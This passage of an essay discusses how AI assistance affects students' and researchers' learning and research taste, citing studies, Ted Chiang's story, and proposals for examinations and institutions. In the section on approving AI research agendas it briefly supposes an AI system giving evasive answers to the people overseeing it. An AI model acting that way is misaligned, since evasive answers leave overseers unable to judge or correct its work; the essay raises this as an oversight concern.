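The Polish doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, whereas students may use AI before they have any skill to lose. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Those who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did 48% better during practice, but 17% worse than the other students in an exam without it. A few minutes of help can have a similar effect. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026)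 reports an experiment in which 354 adults solved fraction problems for about 13 minutes, some with an AI assistant. The experimenters removed the assistant without warning before the last three problems, and the people who had used it did worse on these than those who had worked alone.

Other experiments found benefits. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites one by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an assistant raised 211 people's later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access. The participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. But *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*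 (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where people's later skill depended more on how much reasoning they had done themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

There is less evidence about people doing professional work. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library. None of these studies measured whether people became worse at choosing research problems. They show that people can easily produce better work while learning less, but we can't infer from school exercises how much taste a researcher would lose over ten years.

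### Could AI teach taste faster?

AI might also remove the main obstacle to learning taste, which is that researchers get so little feedback. Suppose a student can pick the better of two problems 70% of the time, and finds out the right answer for ten such choices during a doctorate. The student will get seven right on average, but someone guessing would get at least seven right 17% of the time. With so few results, the student can hardly tell good judgement from luck. If AI agents could try out 100 pairs of problems, the student could check 100 choices, and someone guessing would get 70 or more right only about once in 25,000 attempts.

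*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Tsimerman's description of working with an oracle that could settle any statement but not make definitions: "You immediately ask your oracle a thousand questions." A student with such a system could abandon a false conjecture within minutes instead of spending months trying to prove it.

People could also practise by judging old research proposals and writing down their reasons before finding out what happened. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) describes a similar method for training AI to judge proposals. A teacher model receives a proposal and evidence that emerged later, and uses both to improve the rules of a student model that receives only the proposal. The method also adapts the model to an individual researcher's taste, which would be less useful in a tutor because it might confirm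 the researcher's mistakes.

This is a good argument for using AI to teach tactical taste. It is weaker for strategic taste, because quick feedback comes from problems that are quick to test, and students might learn to prefer those. They could also practise predicting which ideas will work without considering whether anyone needs the results, and they would have no measure of importance equivalent to the win probabilities that Go players learned from.

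### Chiang's interpreters

Ted Chiang's short story *The Evolution of Human Science*, which Nature published in 2000, imagines what human scientists might do if others made all the discoveries. It is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that last received original human research 25 years earlier. The discoveries now come from "metahumans", whose brains were altered by gene therapy before birth. Human scientists try to interpret metahuman work by deciphering poorly translated papers, taking devices apart, and studying metahuman laboratories from a distance.

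In the story, the metahumans mean no harm and there is plenty for everyone, so nobody asks why society should pay for interpreters. Human scientists are also still skilled enough to test an interpretation by experiment, although none has done original research for a generation. The evidence on how people learn makes it doubtful that they would keep this skill. The interpreters are needed because the metahumans seldom explain themselves. Current AI systems, by contrast, explain their work when asked, and future ones may do so better than any human interpreter.

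The interpretation Chiang describes would still be inquiry. The interpreters start from something no human understands, propose an explanation and test it, much as physicists do with nature. They can choose which device to take apart, but they have little influence over what the metahumans investigate.

The editorial's best argument for human research is that metahumans may overlook questions that matter to people, such as how an ordinary adult could gradually become as intelligent as they are. This is a good reason to keep human researchers as long as superhuman minds don't know or care what people want. It would not apply to the machine Litt described, which understands our interests and mostly works on them. People might still want to study that machine's work for the sake of understanding it, as many do with mathematics that others discovered long ago.

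### Approving an agenda that nobody can fully follow

People often approve plans they can't follow in detail. A health minister who doesn't understand the immunology can still decide whether to fund a vaccine programme by asking what the programme is for, what it will cost, what could go wrong and which results would show that it was failing. An AI system could answer such questions about its research agenda and make predictions for people to check along the way, but somebody would have to know enough to notice an evasive answer.

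It is unclear how much knowledge that takes. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* quotes the view that students can't supervise mathematics they couldn't produce themselves. That seems too strict, since a grandmaster recognised AlphaZero's bishop move as clever without having found it, although a beginner would probably have learned little from the same analysis. Koberda's more realistic standard is that people should think for themselves well enough to "understand and evaluate non-human intellectual activity", with AI's help if they like.

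Two medical trials give reason to doubt that human approval is much of a safeguard. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one in which wrong advice from a model misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy. In the other, physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now old and the trial used written cases, but the two results suggest that people can follow bad advice and also fail to benefit from good advice.

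A poor judge can do harm by vetoing good agendas. Suppose that a system proposes 100 agendas, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad, and that a committee vetoes 40% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones:

*bad agendas stopped = 10 × 0.4 = 4*

*good agendas stopped = 90 × 0.1 = 9*

The vetoes are worthwhile only if a bad agenda does more than 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 times as much harm as a good one does good. That may well be true of research on dangerous viruses but probably not of number theory. So the committee should save its vetoes for agendas that could do serious or irreversible harm, and for those whose aims people don't share.

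If the committee approved everything, its approval would be no evidence that an agenda was good. The system would in effect set the agenda, while people remained responsible for it. They would also get no practice at judging, because they would never have to defend a refusal. A funder could test its committee by slipping in some proposals with known flaws. It could also run small versions of some vetoed proposals, since otherwise nobody would find out which vetoes were mistakes.

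### Proposals for training and institutions

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want mathematics departments to judge people less by their papers and more by talks, discussions, oral examinations and mentoring. AI can now write a good paper for somebody who doesn't understand it, but that person would struggle to answer an expert's questions. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests questions for examiners, such as why a definition is natural, what goes wrong without one of its conditions, and how to repair a failed argument. Examiners could test taste more directly by asking which problem the student would work on next, and why.

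The main objection to oral examinations is that they reward the wrong things. Koberda worries that they will favour eloquent native speakers, and that a handful of people could end up deciding what counts as "taste", which is ill-defined. Kontorovich accepts that examiners can't completely avoid such biases. Having several examiners score separately would help, but it wouldn't remove a prejudice they all share.

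Etingof and Gerovitch also propose AI-assisted research labs, in which people think together and carefully check what AI produces. Such groups could restore some of the conversation that students learn from. But Etingof and Gerovitch accept that AI may eventually prioritise questions better than people do. Lab members might then spend their time checking work on problems they did not choose. They could at least keep practising that choice by writing down which problems they would pick before asking the AI for its list.

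Litt wants mathematicians to aim to understand good mathematics and train good mathematicians, rather than to produce as many theorems as possible. In *The End of Mathematics*, he imagines that if universities keep rewarding papers, by 2027 ambitious researchers could be having AI agents pick conjectures, resolve them and check the results, and publishing several short papers a day without learning anything. He also advises against simply rewarding whatever AI is still bad at, because AI improves faster than universities can change their rules.

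One department can't easily make this change alone. If it tells students to spend five years understanding a subject, they may have two papers when they compete for jobs against people with fifty. Hiring committees can count papers in a minute, but an expert needs an afternoon to judge how well someone understands a subject. Litt's proposal therefore depends on many universities changing at about the same time, and on funders being willing to pay for understanding.

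Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI Crisis*, argues that people need time and opportunity to study mathematics in order to achieve its purpose, whatever that is. He cares more about protecting that time and opportunity than about preserving the profession, and thinks the profession's end might not be so bad if something like a universal basic income let people go on doing mathematics. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* proposes that, during training, new researchers do the skill-building parts of their work without AI until they can do and assess those parts independently. Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, add that courses should teach students to pose problems.

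Students also need suitable problems, and these are becoming harder to find. The organisers of an undergraduate summer research programme in Duluth, Minnesota, have looked for projects by screening all new combinatorics papers on a preprint site. Defant, Hodges and Kravitz (2026), in *All Quiet on the AI Front*, write that the number of papers may soon force the organisers to change this approach, perhaps by having an AI assistant make the first selection. That would save time, but the assistant's taste would shape which problems students see.

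Nobody can reserve an open problem for students, because other people's agents can still work on it. It would also be wrong to try when the answer could save lives. But students can practise on problems that AI has already solved, provided they don't look up the answers. Gowers learned a lot at 11 from a pattern that mathematicians had known for centuries. Universities would have to accept that some of this work produces nothing new, and students would have to believe it was still worth doing.

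Koberda and Kontorovich disagree about what would happen if many universities stopped training mathematicians. Kontorovich expects that the universities that kept training them would do better, and that the others would notice and follow. Koberda replies that this could take decades, by which time there might be too few experienced mathematicians left to teach the next generation.
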